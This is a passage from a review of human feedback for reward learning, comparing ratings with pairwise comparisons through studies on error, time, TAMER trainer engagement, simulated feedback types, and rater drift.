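| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In all seven experiments, people made fewer errors and finished sooner when they compared items than when they scored them. This suggests that people don't compare two items by scoring each one in their heads and picking the higher score. If they did, comparisons worked out from their written scores should be as accurate as the ones they make directly. For example, someone may have no idea how many miles apart two cities are but still know that another pair is further apart.

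Rating a robot's behaviour doesn't require that kind of knowledge, so the large gap for distances is probably weak evidence about reward learning. The tagline and search tasks are more like rating behaviour because participants give an opinion about quality, and the gaps for those tasks were only 2 and 5 percentage points. Neither task has correct answers, so the "errors" are disagreements between participants and include real differences in taste. Of the study's materials, the taglines are most like the texts that people judge when training language models, but a tagline takes seconds to read and a long answer may take minutes.

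The times seem to conflict with White and colleagues' finding that people gave more ratings per minute than comparisons. One possible explanation is that the comparing tasks required fewer answers. If ten photographs appear in five pairs, a person gives five answers instead of ten. But this can't explain the results for spelling, distances and piano notes, because the pairs in those tasks linked all the items together. Linking eight paragraphs of text takes at least seven comparisons, so people took at most about 21 seconds per comparison, and about 66 seconds per score.

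A better explanation is that the two studies asked for different kinds of work. Counting every spelling mistake takes much longer than judging which paragraph has more. With video, raters spend most of their time watching and almost none pressing "good" or "bad", and a comparison requires them to watch two clips. Comparisons are therefore likely to save time when a number is hard to produce, and ratings when each item takes a while to view.

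### Noise per answer and the final estimate

A score can carry more information than a comparison, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues analyse this trade-off by assuming that each item has a true quality w. A person who scores the item reports

score = w + random error, with standard deviation σ_c

A person who compares two items picks the first if

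w₁ − w₂ + random error > 0, with standard deviation σ_o

This is the *Thurstone model*, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

If people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of the estimated qualities is σ_c² × d/n. With 10 items, 200 scores and σ_c = 0.5, it is 0.25 × 10/200 = 0.0125. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable error lies between two multiples of σ_o² × d/n. More answers therefore reduce the error at the same rate for both methods. The choice between them depends on the noise per answer (σ_c or σ_o), not on the number of items or answers. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar result for a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

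The theory gives only a very rough idea of how noisy scores have to be before comparisons become the better choice. The two multiples in the 2014 paper are 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ depends on the noise and the range of qualities and is never above 0.25. Even at 0.25, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known values and estimating the noise from those. That works for distances between cities, but a backflip has no known true quality to check the answers against. A designer could instead show people some clips twice and see how often they change their answers, although this wouldn't reveal a mistake that someone makes consistently.

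The researchers also tested the final estimates on the three tasks that had suitable data. They repeatedly drew five people from each version of a task, estimated the items' values from their answers, and compared the estimates with the true values. They measured how well the estimated order matched the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

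| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order on all three tasks and a much smaller squared error on distances. Scores had a slightly smaller squared error on spelling, but the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the standard deviations between draws, which were 0.122 for comparing and 0.207 for scoring. The method for combining scores did not adjust for people who tend to guess high or low. Doing so might have improved the results for scoring.

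Connectivity, which Pukdee and colleagues measured in text datasets, also matters here. If only one pair links two groups of items, an error on that pair shifts every item in one group relative to every item in the other. The upper limit on total squared error then grows with the cube of the number of items, whereas it grows with the square when people compare every pair equally often. Comparing each item with only a few others can work about as well as comparing every pair, if the pairs connect the whole set closely.

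*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) supports this with a simple method that chooses pairs at random and scores items with the Elo system used for chess players. The number of comparisons needed for a given quality of labels grew roughly in proportion to n log n instead of n², where n is the number of items. The paper compares this method with majority voting, in which several people label each item separately and the most common label is used. With a similar number of tasks, comparisons gave labels that were as good or better, depending on how subjective the question was.

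### Keeping a live trainer engaged

People who rate an agent live also have to decide when to respond, so their attention affects both how much feedback they give and how good it is. Several studies of TAMER found that trainers give plenty of feedback early and very little later. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tried to change this by showing trainers more about the agent, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) analysed the experiment further in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*.

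The researchers recruited 70 people online to train a Tetris agent as often as they liked over seven days. They excluded 19 who never started or used the wrong login, which left 51. A control group of 16 used the ordinary TAMER interface. Another 16 saw a bar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

The uncertainty graph was based on how different the current board was from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. The smallest difference had a weight of 0.55, the next 0.3 and the third 0.15. With differences of 2, 4 and 6, for example, the uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. If the trainer then gives feedback on the current board, even by pressing the wrong key, the three smallest differences become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2.

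| | Control | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training time compared with control | – | 220% | 128% |
| Extra placements during training | – | 565% | 274% |
| Extra key presses | – | 165% | 390% |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

(The percentages come from the 2013 paper. The 2015 article gives the first as "2.2 times more", which some readers might take to mean 2.2 times as long in total.)

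Both graphs kept people training for longer, although the increase in placements with the uncertainty graph wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.076). Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but their agents performed worst. Those who saw the performance graph pressed keys less than half as often per placement as the control group, yet their agents performed best. Like Cobot's users, they may have given little feedback because they were satisfied.

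Li and colleagues explain the results with the management saying "you get what you measure". They suspect that people tried to lower the uncertainty bar instead of improving the agent's play. The feedback fits this explanation, as trainers with the uncertainty graph rated a wider variety of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, which the researchers thought would teach the agent little. Within this group, trainers who concentrated on a narrower range of boards had better agents. The 2015 article adds a simulation suggesting that trainers who give poor feedback to reduce uncertainty could produce this result.

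However, the differences in final performance could be due to chance. Neither graph's result differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph). With the same average improvement and spread of scores, the study would have needed roughly seven times as many trainers, or more than 100 per group, for the performance graph's result to reach significance. The evidence that an interface changes how much feedback people give is much stronger than the evidence that it changes how well the agent learns.

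The control group's agents also cleared about 14 times as many lines as Knox and Stone's agents had in their third game. The control group's agents used 46 features instead of about 20, their trainers could return for a week, and the researchers tested them over 20 games after training. Live ratings can therefore teach agents to play Tetris better than TAMER's early agents did.

Competition may be a safer way to keep people interested, because it rewards them for good play by the agent. Li and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which trainers who could see how their agents ranked against other people's gave more feedback and trained better agents. Their later study at the science museum also supports competition.

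Trainers may also give better help if they can tell the agent what to do. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared people who evaluated an agent's actions with people who advised it which action to take. Those who gave advice were more accurate, helped for longer and gave more help in each episode. But advisers must know a good action, a requirement TAMER's designers wanted to avoid, so advice suits simple tasks such as mazes better than controlling a robot with a dozen joints.

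### Six types of feedback from simulated raters

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, using the same procedure for each. They used ten simulated environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. Programs supplied all the feedback, so the results show what a reward model can learn from each type, but not how well people would give it.

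The six types were:

- **Ratings:** a score from 1 to 10, based on dividing the range of true returns into ten equal parts.
- **Comparisons:** a choice between two segments, leaving out pairs with very similar returns.
- **Demonstrations:** an example of good behaviour by a trained expert agent.
- **Corrections:** an expert's improved version of a particular segment.
- **Descriptions:** a value for a group of similar situations and actions.
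- **Descriptive preferences:** a choice between two such groups.

Metz and colleagues made five sets of feedback for each environment, trained reward models on them, and used those models to train new agents. Descriptions and descriptive preferences worked best in most environments, but demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. At least one other type of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. They conclude that these results challenge the assumption that comparisons are the best form of feedback.

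The success of descriptions needs some caution, because in this experiment they come close to giving the reward model the reward function itself. Each description gives the true average reward for a small group of similar situations, and the model gets up to 10,000 of them. A person would have to assign numbers to thousands of combinations of joint angles and movements, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

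They then added errors to the feedback. This reduced the match between learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true ones less well from the start, but errors affected them less. Moderate errors sometimes even helped agents trained on corrections, perhaps by keeping the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar segments too closely.

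This test can't show whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable in practice, because Metz and colleagues added similar-sized errors to every type of feedback. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the size of people's errors depended on both the task and the form of the question. For example, someone might make twice as many errors when rating as when comparing on one task, and the same number on another. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring people's errors and using them to build more realistic simulations.

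The experiment also shows that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train an agent. On Ant, the four-legged robot, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones, but the agents still did much worse than an agent trained on the true reward. On the humanoid robot, some agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely. Designers therefore can't determine which form of feedback will produce the better agent from a study that only counts how many judgements people get right.

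Averaging the predictions of the reward models for all six types matched the best single type on Cheetah, but did no better than the average of the individual types on a two-legged walking robot. Giving more weight to the more certain models didn't reliably solve this problem.

### Shifting scales and how to correct them

In Shah and colleagues' model, errors are random and average out over many answers. Real raters also have systematic biases. One person may always give higher scores than another. A rater's standards may change over time (*drift*), for example because the agent has improved or the rater is getting tired. An early number or example may also influence later judgements (*anchoring*). A rater who gives the first clip 7 out of 10 may keep later scores close to 7, even if the first clip turns out to be unusually good.

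Suppose two clips deserve scores of 60 and 55. A rater scores the worse clip first and gives it 55. An hour later, the same rater has become 10 points stricter and gives the better clip only 50, so the scores put the clips in the wrong order. If the rater had seen both clips together, the same strictness would have applied to each, and the rater would still have preferred the better one. Comparisons cancel this kind of bias, which is probably the strongest practical argument for them.

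A constant difference between raters is the easiest problem to fix. Subtracting each person's average score removes it, as long as everyone rates a similar mix of clips. Otherwise, a person who gets all the worst clips will look like a strict rater, and the correction will wrongly raise those clips' scores. One way to check for this is to have everyone rate a few of the same clips. Subtracting the average also doesn't give people's scores a common unit. Dividing by each person's standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did, is meant to do that, but it hides real differences in how strongly people feel.

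Drift is harder to correct, because a single adjustment for a whole session makes early ratings too high or late ones too low. Pref-GUIDE and reward sketching largely avoid the problem by comparing ratings only within a few seconds or a single episode, but they use less of the information that links clips from different parts of a session.

Kharyal and colleagues relate R4's changeable classes to *response shift*, a change in people's internal standards over time. Being able to add a class may also reduce anchoring, because the early clips no longer fix the ends of the scale.

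This flexibility doesn't correct old ratings, though. If a rater called a shaky walk "good" in the first ten minutes and would now call it "ok", the old rating stays in the data unless they go back and change it. Showing some early clips again near the end would reveal how far the rater's standards have moved, but it would take time the rater could have spent on new clips.

Comparisons cancel out drift in a rater's strictness, but not drift in what the rater cares about. For example, a person may prefer a slow, steady walk to a fast, wobbly one while the robot keeps falling, then make the opposite choice once falls become rare. Both answers may be reasonable at the time, but a reward model trained on both will learn a compromise.

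### The shortage of tests with people

Muslimani and Taylor, two of the researchers behind R4, reviewed comparison-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024. They reported in 2025 that fewer than half had been tested on people other than the algorithms' own authors. Comparisons therefore became the standard form of feedback with little direct evidence of how most of these algorithms work with ordinary raters.

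Authors who test their own algorithm are a poor substitute for other raters, because they know which behaviour it should produce and which kinds of feedback it handles well. Simulated raters apply the task reward perfectly, or with errors that follow a formula, and never get bored, change their minds or misunderstand the instructions. Both kinds of test are useful for finding faults in an algorithm, but neither can show how much effort it will take to teach an agent something new.

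The studies that recruited outsiders mostly address separate parts of the question. Shah and colleagues randomly assigned people to score or compare, but never trained an agent on their answers. Li and colleagues trained agents with 51 people, but all of them gave ratings. White and colleagues' user study comes closest to addressing the whole question, but it was small and used only two rating classes.

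A stronger test would have people who don't know the algorithms rate or compare clips from the same task, with equal paid time for each method. It would repeat some clips to measure consistency, train agents on the answers, and have other people judge the agents' final behaviour. Matching the time is fairer than matching the number of answers, because it gives a faster form of feedback credit for its speed.
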